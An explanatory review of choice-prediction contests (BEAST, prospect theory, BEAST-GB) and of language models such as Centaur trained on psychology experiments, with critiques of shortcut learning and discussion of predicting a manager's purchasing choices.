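In a simple problem of this type, option A pays 3 shekels for certain, and option B pays 4 shekels with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Participants chose between the two options 25 times. They got no feedback on the first five choices, but after each later choice they saw what both options had paid.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the data from both contests. The 926 participants, mostly students in Israel, each faced 30 of the 270 problems and made 694,500 choices in total. Some options had as many as ten possible outcomes, and some problems did not state the probabilities for option B. The set included problems that produce 14 known anomalies of human choice, such as loss aversion and the Ellsberg paradox, in which people avoid gambles with unknown probabilities.

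The 2015 contest had 90 training problems and 60 test problems. The 2018 contest used all 150 of these and 60 new ones for training, and another 60 for testing. For each test problem, entrants predicted the share of choices that were option B in each of five blocks of five trials. The score was the MSE over all 300 predictions. Researchers usually multiply it by 100, so a score of 1 means a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

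The 2018 contest was run so that nobody could adjust a model to the test data. Entrants had to submit their complete code by 24 July, before seeing the test problems. The organisers published the problems a day later and released the choices only after the entrants had run their code and submitted their predictions. They also checked that the code of the ten best entries produced the submitted predictions.

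### How BEAST works

The organisers gave all entrants a cognitive model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) as a baseline. BEAST simulates many people and counts how many choose each option. A simulated person chooses B if

$$(EV_B - EV_A) + (S_B - S_A) + e > 0$$

The first term is the difference between the person's best estimates of the two expected values. In the example, A's expected value is 3 and B's is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the term favours B by 0.2.

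For the second term, the person imagines how each option might turn out, between one and three times, and averages the results. Each imagined outcome comes from one of four sampling tools. Unbiased sampling draws outcomes with their true probabilities. Equal weighting treats all possible outcomes as equally likely. The sign tool only distinguishes gains from losses, so a gain of 3 is as good as a gain of 4. Contingent pessimism assumes the worst outcome, but only in some kinds of problem.

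The third term, $e$, is normally distributed noise. BEAST reduces it when the problem is trivial, for example when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect.

Suppose a person imagines one outcome per option, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and the sign tool counts every gain as 4. The tools then lead to very different choices:

| Sampling tool | Imagined advantage of B over A | Probability of choosing B |
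|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | +1 (80% of the time) or −3 (20%) | 0.60 |
| Equal weighting | +1 (50%) or −3 (50%) | 0.40 |
| Sign | 0 (80%) or −4 (20%) | 0.44 |
| Contingent pessimism | −3 | 0.08 |

In BEAST, unbiased sampling becomes more common as feedback accumulates, so the model predicts that people will choose B more often. Small samples also explain why people with experience often neglect rare events. If an option causes a large loss 5% of the time, three unbiased draws will include no loss 86% of the time.

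BEAST has only a handful of parameters, which describe how much people differ in noise, sample size and use of the model's tools. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) ran BEAST with the published parameter values, which were the same for every problem, and simulated 1,500 people per problem. Each simulated person's noise level was a random number between 0 and 7.

### BEAST and prospect theory

The most influential theory of such choices is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. It gives each option a value of

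$$V = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\,v(x_i)$$

where $v$ converts a payoff into a subjective value, with losses counting more than gains, and $\pi$ converts a probability into a weight. The theory evaluates each option by itself, whereas BEAST's samples compare the two options, so it matters which one is better most of the time. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, point out another difference. Prospect theory takes for granted that people believe the stated probabilities. BEAST assumes that people have doubts about them and behave as if they were using the description to recall similar situations and what worked then.

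Plonsky and colleagues compared the theories on choices made before any feedback, where prospect theory should do best. On 48 test problems, BEAST had a mean squared error of 1.00, and a version of prospect theory with noisy choices had an error of 1.98. A version without noise had an error of 14.06, mainly because it predicts that everyone will choose the same option. If 70% of people choose B, a prediction of 100% gives a squared error of 9 on this scale. The comparison was not quite equal, since BEAST's parameters were also fitted to choices after feedback and to problems with unknown probabilities.

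### Theory and machine learning in 2015

The 2015 results, as Bourgin and colleagues list them together with later scores on the same test problems, show how badly standard machine learning did without theory:

| Model | MSE × 100 |
|---|---|
| Neural network on the raw description of the gambles | 7.39 |
| Best of the other standard methods on raw descriptions | 5.52 |
| BEAST | 0.99 |
| Winner of the contest, a small extension of BEAST | 0.88 |
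| Random forest with theory-based features | 0.87 |
| Ensemble with theory-based features and BEAST's prediction | 0.70 |
| Neural network pretrained on BEAST's simulated choices | 0.53 |

The raw network's predictions were typically off by 27 percentage points, and BEAST's by 10. Severe overfitting is the likely reason for the network's larger error, since it had only 450 choice rates to learn from, one for each of five blocks in 90 problems.

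Theory-based features are numbers calculated from the description of the gambles. One is the probability that A pays more than B minus the probability that B pays more than A. In the example it is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so B usually pays more. A model given only the raw payoffs and probabilities would have to learn this calculation from the data. Even with these features, a neural network scored 1.81, which was worse than BEAST.

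*Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016) describes one of the 25 entries, which combined behavioural features with machine learning. The entry scored 1.24 and came 14th, behind 13 variants of BEAST but ahead of every other entry that was not a variant. The organisers had given BEAST to all entrants as a starting point, which partly explains why its variants took the top places. Entrants could use other theories, but no model based on prospect theory reached the top ten.

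### Pretraining a network on a theory

The lowest score in the table comes from a method that Bourgin and colleagues call a cognitive model prior. It uses the theory to generate as much artificial training data as the network needs:

1. Generate about 100,000 new problems with the contest's own procedure, leaving out duplicates and any problem from the contest itself.
2. Run BEAST on each problem to get a predicted choice rate.
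3. Train a neural network to reproduce BEAST's predictions from the raw description of the gambles.
4. Continue training on the human choice rates, with a much smaller step size.

The step size was 0.001 for imitating BEAST and 0.000001 for the human data. The second step size is so small that the weights stay close to the ones that imitate BEAST unless many human choices move them in the same direction. This is similar to a penalty on large weights, except that it keeps the weights near those that imitate a psychological theory instead of near zero. The finished network needs only the raw description of the gambles and no longer uses BEAST.

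For the 2018 contest, Bourgin and colleagues generated 85,000 problems and used a revised version of BEAST. The network scored 0.48. The contest's winner had scored 0.57 and BEAST 0.70, so the network's error was 16% lower than the winner's and 31% lower than BEAST's. (The paper's text gives 16% as the improvement over BEAST, which doesn't match its own table.)

The figures 0.53 and 0.48 are not contest results. Bourgin and colleagues also tried about 20,000 network settings across the whole paper, so some of the gain may come from settings that happened to suit a few dozen test problems.

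### The 2018 winner and its rivals

In 2018, 46 teams registered and 20 entries arrived in time. All but one used some psychological theory. The winning team included Bourgin and several co-authors, and its model used gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each trained to predict the errors left by the previous ones. The inputs were the description of the gambles, theory-based features and BEAST's own prediction. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so the trees mostly made small corrections.

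Plonsky and colleagues express accuracy as an equivalent number of observations, the number of people one would have to observe before their average predicted the next person as well as the model does. Suppose individuals' choice rates on a problem vary around the population rate with variance $S^2$. The average of $n$ people then predicts another person with an expected squared error of $S^2 + S^2/n$. A model whose squared distance from the population rate is $M$ has an expected error of $S^2 + M$. The two are equal when

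$$n = \frac{S^2}{M}$$

The published scores are consistent with a variance of about 0.1125. Since 120 people faced each test problem, the observed average has an error of 0.1125/120, or about 0.0009. Subtracting this from the winner's MSE of 0.0057 leaves about 0.0048. Dividing 0.1125 by the unrounded difference gives 23.7.

| Model in 2018 | MSE × 100 | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
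| Winner | 0.57 | 23.7 |
| Best purely psychological entry | 0.59 | 22.7 |
| BEAST, revised version | 0.70 | 18.5 |
| Only entry without psychological theory | about 0.83 | 15.2 |

The 0.83 is calculated from the entry's 15.2 observations. By the same formula, the later pretrained network would be equivalent to about 29 people. For someone who only needs the average choice on one problem, asking 24 people would be about as accurate as using the winning model. A perfect model would have scored about 0.09, so even the best entries had a lot of room for improvement.

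The ranking of the top entries is not very informative. The best purely psychological entry was a version of BEAST that changed the balance between expected value and mental sampling, and its score differed from the winner's by only 0.02. When the organisers redrew the 60 test problems at random 2,501 times, the plausible range for this difference ran from −0.135 to 0.175. Fourteen entries were not reliably worse than the winner. The entry without theory was reliably worse, but it had still learned much more than the raw network of 2015. More training problems, a better choice of method and different test problems could all have contributed to this improvement.

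Plonsky and colleagues retrained the winning model and a similar one without parts of the theory to find out which inputs mattered. Both models got worse when either BEAST's prediction or the separate features were removed. They then tried the same approach on two-person games from an earlier contest, where the first player either opts out or lets the second player's choice determine the payoffs. For first players, the combined model scored 0.69, compared with 0.77 without the theory's overall prediction and 0.99 without the separate features. The winner of that contest had scored 0.74. For second players, the combined model scored 0.40 and would have tied for fifth place, because the four better entries used psychological ideas that it lacked.

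### Predicting individuals

The results so far are for population rates, but a second track of the 2018 contest asked for predictions about 30 individuals on five problems each. Entrants could see each person's 625 choices on 25 other problems, and how at least 90 other people had chosen on the target problems.

The simplest baseline ignored the personal records and predicted that everyone would behave like the average person. It scored 9.399 (lower is better), and none of the 12 entries beat it. The official winner, which also relied on averages, scored 9.405. One team used a variant of BEAST to predict the people who behaved like that model and the average to predict everyone else, and scored 9.415. A method similar to those that recommend films from other viewers' ratings scored 9.630.

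A score of 9.4 means a typical miss of 31 percentage points for each person. This is much larger than the errors on population rates because nearly all of it comes from differences between people and from noise in their choices. The entrants could not learn those differences from the personal records. One reason may be that choices between gambles are a poor measure of a person's lasting attitude to risk, as the reliability of 0.25 in Bagaïni and colleagues' review suggests. The test, which used 150 combinations of person and problem, may also have been too small to show a modest gain.

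The baseline also relied on the average choice of many other people who had faced exactly the same problems, which is rarely available outside the laboratory. A purchasing assistant, for example, usually has no such average for a new pair of offers. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the language model got no average for the problem, and a person's 13 earlier choices did improve the predictions considerably.

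### When there is much more data

The choices13k dataset, which contains the online gamble data that Thomas and colleagues compared with laboratory choices, also shows how the value of theory depends on the amount of data. Bourgin and colleagues collected its 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. They set aside 20% of the problems for testing and trained two kinds of network on increasing shares of the rest. One kind started from random weights, and the other was first trained to imitate BEAST.

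| Share of training data | Approximate number of problems | Reduction in MSE × 100 from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 2.3 (from 3.9 to 1.6) |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.002 (from 0.947 to 0.945) |

Pretraining cut the error by more than half when the network had about as many training problems as the 2015 contest provided. With 10,400 problems, pretraining made practically no difference to accuracy, though the pretrained network still learned faster. Trained on 4% of those problems, or about 416, the pretrained network scored 1.38, slightly better than the 1.41 of a random forest trained on all of them.

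Both networks may have been close to the noise ceiling by the end. If online workers differ as much as the participants in the 2018 contest, an average of 16 people has a sampling error of 0.1125/16, or 0.70 on this scale, so a score of 0.945 leaves little room for any theory to improve. The small final difference shows that the network no longer needed BEAST on this dataset, but a test with more people per problem might have shown a larger gap.

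In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues used choices13k to test the theories. According to Reichman and colleagues, Peterson's team built each theory's assumptions into the structure of a neural network. For example, a network restricted to prospect theory's formula can still learn the shapes of $v$ and $\pi$ from the data. Its score shows how well the best possible version of the theory can predict choices. If an unrestricted network predicts much better, the formula must be missing something.

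The unrestricted network predicted better, but prospect theory matched it once loss aversion and the weighting of probabilities were allowed to depend on the context. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* lists the largest and smallest outcomes and the variability of the outcomes among the details that matter. It describes the result as a mixture of earlier theories, in which the features of the gamble determine which strategy people use.

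However, models trained on these online choices transferred poorly to the laboratory, so part of the apparent effect of context could come from people who paid little attention. Thomas and colleagues also looked for features of the gambles that explain the difference between the datasets. The raw payoffs and probabilities explained only 12% of the variation in the gap between a network trained on laboratory data and one trained on choices13k. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding psychological features raised it to 58%. A standard automatic method for explaining networks didn't lead them to these features.

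### BEAST-GB and the matrix games

Two articles published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in late 2025 reach different conclusions about theory and data. The first, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), tests the 2018 winner, now called BEAST-GB (GB stands for gradient boosting), on two large datasets. BEAST-GB predicted better than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It kept this advantage even where BEAST alone did poorly.

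Bronevetsky (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, a summary of a talk by Plonsky, gives a figure for this accuracy. It uses a measure called completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{base}}$ is the error of a simple baseline and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the error of a perfect model, which is the noise ceiling. A model that matches the baseline scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. BEAST-GB reached 96.2% and was also accurate after training on few records.

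The model also transferred well to experiments it was not trained on. Its predictions of people's choices were slightly more accurate than predictions based on another experiment with the same payoffs but a different screen layout. According to Bronevetsky's summary, each real experiment has its own peculiarities, whereas the model learns what is common to many of them. This transfer is stronger evidence for theory than the pretraining results, since a proxy often has to work in conditions unlike those in its training data.

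The second article, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, is about choices whose payoffs depend on what another person does. In a matrix game, two players each pick an action without seeing the other's choice, and a table gives the payoffs for every combination. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated games, looking at initial play, before players could learn from experience. A deep neural network predicted these decisions better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

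Zhu and colleagues then modified the network to make it interpretable. They found that people's ability to reason about the other player and choose the best response depends heavily on the game's complexity. A theory that assigns each person a fixed level of reasoning would not account for this.

### Theory first or data first

The contest results are a good argument for starting with theory. Most researchers have far fewer than 10,000 problems, and with only a hundred or so, a good theory is more useful than a flexible model. Erev and colleagues add that contests can also correct theories. They think reviewers tend to favour papers that share the reviewers' own assumptions, which helps explain why researchers spent decades refining models like prospect theory. Contest entries are ranked by accuracy, whatever their assumptions, and the best models rested on assumptions quite different from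 those of prospect theory and similar models.

The argument for starting with data is that theories reach their limits sooner. Large datasets revealed patterns in how people choose between gambles and play matrix games that decades of theory had missed, and researchers could then turn some of those patterns into better theories. Reichman and colleagues therefore see scarce data as an important bottleneck and suggest using algorithms to choose the most informative experiments. Theory-based features also take expert work to design, and BEAST exists only because psychologists had studied gambles for so long. No theory for predicting a manager's choice of supplier is nearly as well tested.

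It isn't always possible to turn a good predictor into a readable theory. Reichman and colleagues give the example of a person who accepts an option if it has enough attractive features, where each feature either counts fully or not at all. Finding the exact list of features that fits a set of choices is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Fitting a rule with arbitrary decimal weights is easy, and the rule can predict just as well, but it doesn't show which features the person cares about. Real datasets may be easier than the worst case, so this problem may not arise in practice.

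Proponents of the two approaches disagree more about which situation is typical than about the results. Theory adds little accuracy when a proxy has a large record from the conditions in which it will be used, but it is more valuable when the record is short or the conditions change. BEAST-GB's results suggest that combining the two approaches is the safest choice where a good theory exists. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (2024) combines them differently, by making BEAST itself learnable. The resulting model predicted about as well as deep networks on the largest public dataset, and researchers can still see why it makes a prediction.

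Erev and colleagues accept that accuracy isn't enough if nobody understands the winning model. They propose contests in which entrants describe their model on one page and independent judges use that description to work out what the model predicts for new problems. A model would score well only if the judges could work out its predictions and those predictions were right.

### From small gambles to other decisions

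The stakes in these experiments were very low. Participants earned about 40 shekels (11 US dollars) on average, and the payment depended on one randomly selected choice out of 750. If one option was worth 5 shekels more than the other on average, choosing it once raised a participant's expected earnings by less than a fifth of a US cent. People may think harder, or become more cautious, when they could lose their job over a decision, but the contests contain no data on this.

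The test problems came from the same kind of procedure as many of the training problems, so the contests measured how well a model handles new gambles, not new kinds of decision. The screen showed everything relevant in numbers, except for the deliberately hidden probabilities. Real options are usually described incompletely and in words. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) moves closer to this by describing the gambles in words. In one of its approaches, a language model extracts BEAST-inspired features from the text, and a regression model learns to predict choices from them.

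If BEAST is right, some people turn down the better gamble because they treat unlikely outcomes as likely or focus on the worst case. A proxy that predicts these choices accurately and acts on its predictions would make the same mistakes on their behalf.

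## Language models trained on choices from many experiments

The contest entries learned from hundreds of problems of a single kind. Most decisions, such as a manager's choice of supplier, have no dataset like that. An alternative is to train one model on choices from many different experiments and hope that some of what it learns carries over to the new decision. This is partial pooling across tasks instead of people. For example, if people weigh a small early reward against a larger later one in much the same way across settings, experiments on delayed payments are evidence about how much the manager will pay for early delivery.

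Differences in format used to be the main obstacle to training one model on many experiments. A network built for gambles takes payoffs and probabilities as inputs, so it has no input for the delivery date in a choice between suppliers. A language model takes text, so it can learn from any experiment that can be described in words. Its original training also provides relevant background, such as what a supplier is and why late deliveries are a nuisance.

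### Turning experiments into text

The best-known attempt uses Psych-101, a dataset that Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled from 160 psychological experiments for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). The dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, or about 178 choices per person.

The researchers transcribed every experiment by hand. Each document covers one participant's whole session, starting with the instructions and then giving, for every trial, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, the participant chooses between lottery N, which pays 4 points with a probability of 80%, and lottery U, which pays 3 points for certain, and the text records that they pressed U. Other documents describe slot machines with unknown payoffs, letters to remember, or tarot cards that predict the weather. Double angle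 brackets enclose every choice so that a program can find it. A purchasing log could take the same form, with two offers described in words, followed by the letter of the one the manager took.

The format excludes experiments that can't be expressed in words, and the documents contain no information about a participant's age, personality or income. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge a strong bias towards participants from rich Western countries.

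### Training only on the choices

Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, trained further on this dataset. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. Centaur predicts a person's choice by predicting the letter of the key they pressed.

Training left Llama's own weights unchanged and added small adapters to its layers. If a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix of weights $W$, the new output is

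$$Y = XW + \alpha\,X L_1 L_2$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and only the narrow matrices $L_1$ and $L_2$ change during training. For example, a $W$ with 8,192 rows and columns contains 67 million numbers. With the width of 8 that the researchers chose (the adapter's rank), $L_1$ and $L_2$ together contain only 131,072. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15% to the number of weights. Their small size limits how far training can move the model, much as a penalty on large weights does.

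The loss counts only the tokens that record a human choice:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{choices}} \ln P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{all earlier text})$$

Here $N$ is the number of such tokens. Psych-101 has about 24 tokens of text for every choice, so training with an ordinary loss would mostly teach the model to predict how psychologists word their instructions. Centaur still reads that text, but the loss doesn't include its predictions of it. Backpropagation carries the prediction errors to the adapters. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor, and longer training led to overfitting.

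### New people, altered tasks and new domains

In each experiment, Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of training. They also tested Centaur on experiments that Psych-101 doesn't contain. The table gives the average log loss per response, where lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Guessing evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
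| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | 1.61 with five options |

Centaur's log loss of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 0.64 to the choice the person made, compared with 0.56 for Llama. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive model did in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

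In the second test, people chose between magic carpets instead of the spaceships used in Psych-101. The third test added an option to a game with two slot machines. The logical reasoning questions came from a law school admission test, which normally offers five answers per question. If all the responses were to five-answer questions, Centaur did no better than guessing, and it beat Llama mainly by being less confident in wrong predictions.

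Some of the cognitive models compared with Centaur were weak baselines. Each used one set of parameters for all participants, although researchers normally fit such models to each person, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. For the game with three slot machines, the parameters came from the game with two. Centaur, by contrast, can adjust to each person because its input includes all of that person's choices so far.

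In the data from the 2018 gamble contest, the cognitive model scored 0.66 on individual choices, barely better than guessing, while Llama scored 0.41 without any training on Psych-101. Participants faced each problem 25 times, so their earlier choices on it probably made most of the later ones easy to predict. When the developers asked Centaur to predict each response in isolation, in one experiment on gambles and one on delayed rewards, it only matched the cognitive models. These results are encouraging for a purchasing assistant, which needs a model that can adjust to someone by reading their log, but they don't show that Centaur models choices between gambles better than the theories do.

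On some tasks, giving a language model a description of the task may work about as well as training it on human choices. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the spaceship task that they could retrieve when needed. These models' fit to human choices came close to Centaur's, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

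The most independent test of transfer comes from software engineering. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, converted nine studies of how people read computer code into the Psych-101 format. Participants had predicted a program's output, rated its readability or looked for errors. Centaur scored 1.63 on average and Llama 1.85, where lower is better. Centaur was significantly better in seven of the nine studies and slightly worse in one, on code patterns known to confuse readers. Psych-101 contains no tasks like these, so some of what Centaur learned does carry over. However, the comparison included no model trained on programmers' answers, so it doesn't show how Centaur would do against one.

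### How much depends on size

A model with 70 billion weights is expensive to run, so Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion weights, on Psych-101. Their main comparisons use eight models from two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3, that all accept sessions up to the same length.

Training on Psych-101 lowered the log loss for new participants in familiar experiments by 0.188 nats on average (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), which raises the typical probability given to the actual choice by about a fifth. Model size had a much smaller effect. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion weights lowered the loss by 0.019 nats in the Qwen3 family, and going from 1 to 8 billion lowered it by 0.024 nats in the Llama family. With wide enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion weights matched Centaur.

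On unfamiliar experiments, size mattered far more. Oh and Gobet took 18 experiments from Psych-201, the larger successor dataset of Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. On the familiar experiments, the eight models' scores had ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537. On the new ones they ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. The next table shows how many nats a tenfold increase in size gained before and after training on Psych-101:

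| Family | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Training on Psych-101 nearly made up for a model's small size on the experiments it covered, but hardly did so on other experiments. All fourteen models trained on Psych-101 beat the best model without that training, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, on the covered experiments, but only three beat it on the others.

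More participants would probably not help much. Oh and Gobet trained models on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and half of the data, keeping all 160 experiments in each subset. Successive doublings, up to the full data set, improved the largest model by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. Oh and Gobet suspect that more varied experiments would help more, but they did not vary the number of experiments.

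### Choosing a model for a small dataset

Suppose the purchasing assistant has the manager's twenty choices and no others like them. Supplier choice is an unfamiliar task for all these models, so the developer should use the largest model they can afford. Training on Psych-101 may improve it, but a small model with that training could easily do worse than a large one without it. The choice of starting model also matters because companies usually train language models further to follow instructions and chat. According to Oh and Gobet's summary of the Psych-201 paper, this extra training makes models less like people across model families and sizes.

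The developer can test the candidate models on the manager's choices, but twenty choices are too few to show reliably which model is better. Suppose one model is better by an average of 0.1 nats per choice, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across choices. With 20 choices, the average difference has a standard error of 0.11, so the better model often looks worse. It takes about 100 choices for the true difference to be twice the standard error. With fewer, published tests on unfamiliar tasks are a better guide than the developer's own comparison.

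The manager's twenty choices are more useful as part of the model's input. Centaur's results suggest that language models can learn a lot about a person from earlier choices in the same session. But models can't learn from Psych-101 or Psych-201 how someone's caution with gambles relates to their caution with suppliers, because neither dataset links a person's choices across experiments. Studies of digital twins do collect records that are linked this way.

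These models also shouldn't be used to estimate the noise ceiling for purchases. Oh and Gobet recommend using them this way only for experiments like those in the training data, where models of very different sizes score nearly the same.

### Taking away the instructions

A model may predict choices well through shortcut learning, which means relying on a pattern that happens to predict the answers in both the training and test data but has little to do with the decision. In some experiments, for example, the next offer is worse if the person accepts and better if they refuse, so the answers tend to alternate near the point of indifference. A model could predict them from the alternation alone and fail with a manager whose offers arrive in no particular order.

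Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, looked for shortcuts by changing the input in four tasks. In one condition, they deleted the instructions and kept the description of each trial. In another, they kept only the sequence of choices. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice, regardless of the rest of the text.

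Without instructions, or when told to output J, Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the cognitive models did in all four tasks. Given only the sequence of choices, it did so in two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and achieves its scores by overfitting to statistical cues. But they also report that in every comparison it predicted significantly better with the original text, so the changes removed something it used.

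Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that the researchers told Centaur to choose option A and it continued to choose the correct answers. This differs slightly from the published result, because the test measured how well Centaur's probabilities fitted people's choices rather than how often its answers stayed the same. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the findings but had not received a response by publication.

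The instruction to output J is a questionable test for a decision proxy. Suppose the text says to press J every time, but the record below it shows that the person pressed J 13 times and I 12 times. This person is not following the instruction, so a good proxy should give J a probability of about one half on the next trial. Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, not to obey commands. A fairer test would look at the first choice, before the record can contradict the instruction.

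Centaur predicts new people's choices well, so the claim that it overfits should also be treated with caution. Ding told Live Science that a test can miss overfitting when the training and test data share the same shortcuts. That is a reasonable concern about the test on the 10% of participants kept out of training, because they took part in the same experiments as everyone else, but it applies less to the code-reading studies.

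### Keeping the history and hiding the content

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu examined how much of Centaur's accuracy comes from a person's earlier choices. They report that Centaur beat the cognitive models even when it received no description of the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the choice history. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, and that it may be insensitive to the task.

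Oh and Gobet removed information more gradually, in 27 experiments and with their own eight models instead of Centaur. Their most informative condition keeps the layout of every trial but replaces the content with vague words. A "big white square" becomes "a shape", and "50 points" becomes "some points". They measured the share of learned information that remained:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{log loss with altered input}}{\ln k - \text{log loss with full input}}$$

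Here $k$ is the number of options, and $\ln k$ is the log loss of guessing evenly. $R$ is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. The last column of the table applies their average results to a two-option task in which the model scores 0.50 with full input:

| Input | $R$ | Log loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.53 |
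| Vague words in place of stimuli and feedback | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Choice history only | −0.26 | 0.74 |

The step from specific to vague words accounts for 75.7% of the total loss, compared with 12.5% for the instructions and 11.7% for the layout of the trials. The paper's abstract says that hiding the content destroys 75.7% of the learned information, but that step alone lowers $R$ by 0.96. The percentage is smaller because it is a share of the total loss, 1.26, which is greater than everything the models had learned.

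A model can do worse than guessing only by being confidently wrong. These models were not trained on sessions full of vague words, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing content. Training new models on the vague version would separate the two effects. The result shows that these models need more than the sequence of choices or the layout of the trials, but it may exaggerate how much they depend on the content.

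Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent. It changed them a good deal in an experiment on delayed rewards, where each offer depended on the previous answer. A good predictor should behave this way, though they tested only one task of each type.

### How the tests fit together

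In all the studies that removed instructions, prediction accuracy fell relatively little. The trial descriptions repeat most of the information in the instructions. In one of Liu and Ding's tasks, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens, and the text after each choice gives the points they earned and the points they could have earned. A reader could work out the aim from a few such trials.

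Liu and Ding, and also Xie and Zhu, found that choice history alone could be enough to beat cognitive models, while Oh and Gobet found that it scored worse than guessing. Both can be true because the baselines differ. For the tree-planting task, the published cognitive model scored 0.91, much worse than the 0.69 from guessing evenly. If a model with only the choice history scored 0.80, it would beat the cognitive model comfortably, but its $R$ against Centaur's published score of 0.38 with full input would be (0.69 − 0.80)/(0.69 − 0.38), or about −0.35. Liu and Ding chose the four tasks on which Centaur had its largest lead over the cognitive models, which tends to select tasks where those models are poor.

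The choice of tasks also matters. Oh and Gobet note that the accuracy Xie and Zhu recovered from choice history came from two tasks with strong sequential patterns, and that it disappears when results are averaged over 27 tasks.

How much the models depend on the history of earlier choices is still disputed. Oh and Gobet kept that history in all their altered inputs, so their results can't show what happens without it. When Xie and Zhu removed the history, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models in some tasks. The developers' own test with isolated responses also suggests that the history matters. Most likely, the models usually need both the content and the history, and the balance varies by task.

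Lehmen and colleagues tested Centaur with all eight combinations of including or removing the code, the task description and the earlier trials. In five of the nine studies, removing the code made predictions much worse, while removing the description or the earlier trials made little difference. Removing the earlier trials worsened Llama's predictions more than Centaur's. But part of Centaur's lead was trivial. The lead grew sharply when the input contained no useful information, probably because Centaur had learned that answers in experiments are usually a single character.

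A manager who has ordered from the same supplier ten times in a row will probably do so again, so a proxy that ignored this history would be worse. Relying on history becomes a problem when it stops being informative, for instance when a new supplier enters the market or a trusted one goes bankrupt.

### Prediction without a theory

Other critics accept Centaur's scores but deny that it explains anything. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that it could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. They see it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the developers didn't test it on many of the specific effects that distinguish psychological theories. It also argues that Centaur lacks basic human limits and so behaves implausibly when researchers change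 an experiment in simple ways or give absurd instructions.

The second objection matters more for a proxy. An assistant can use a good prediction without an explanation, but it will eventually face changed conditions. Oh and Gobet agree that these models contain no theory of how people choose, but value them for showing where existing theories miss something predictable.

Binz and colleagues give an example of that use. In an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, people chose between two products that four experts of different reliability had rated as good or bad. A language model given the data generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. On a measure that penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that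 Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. There, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more good ratings. A rule that blends counting with trust in the better experts scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and is still readable.

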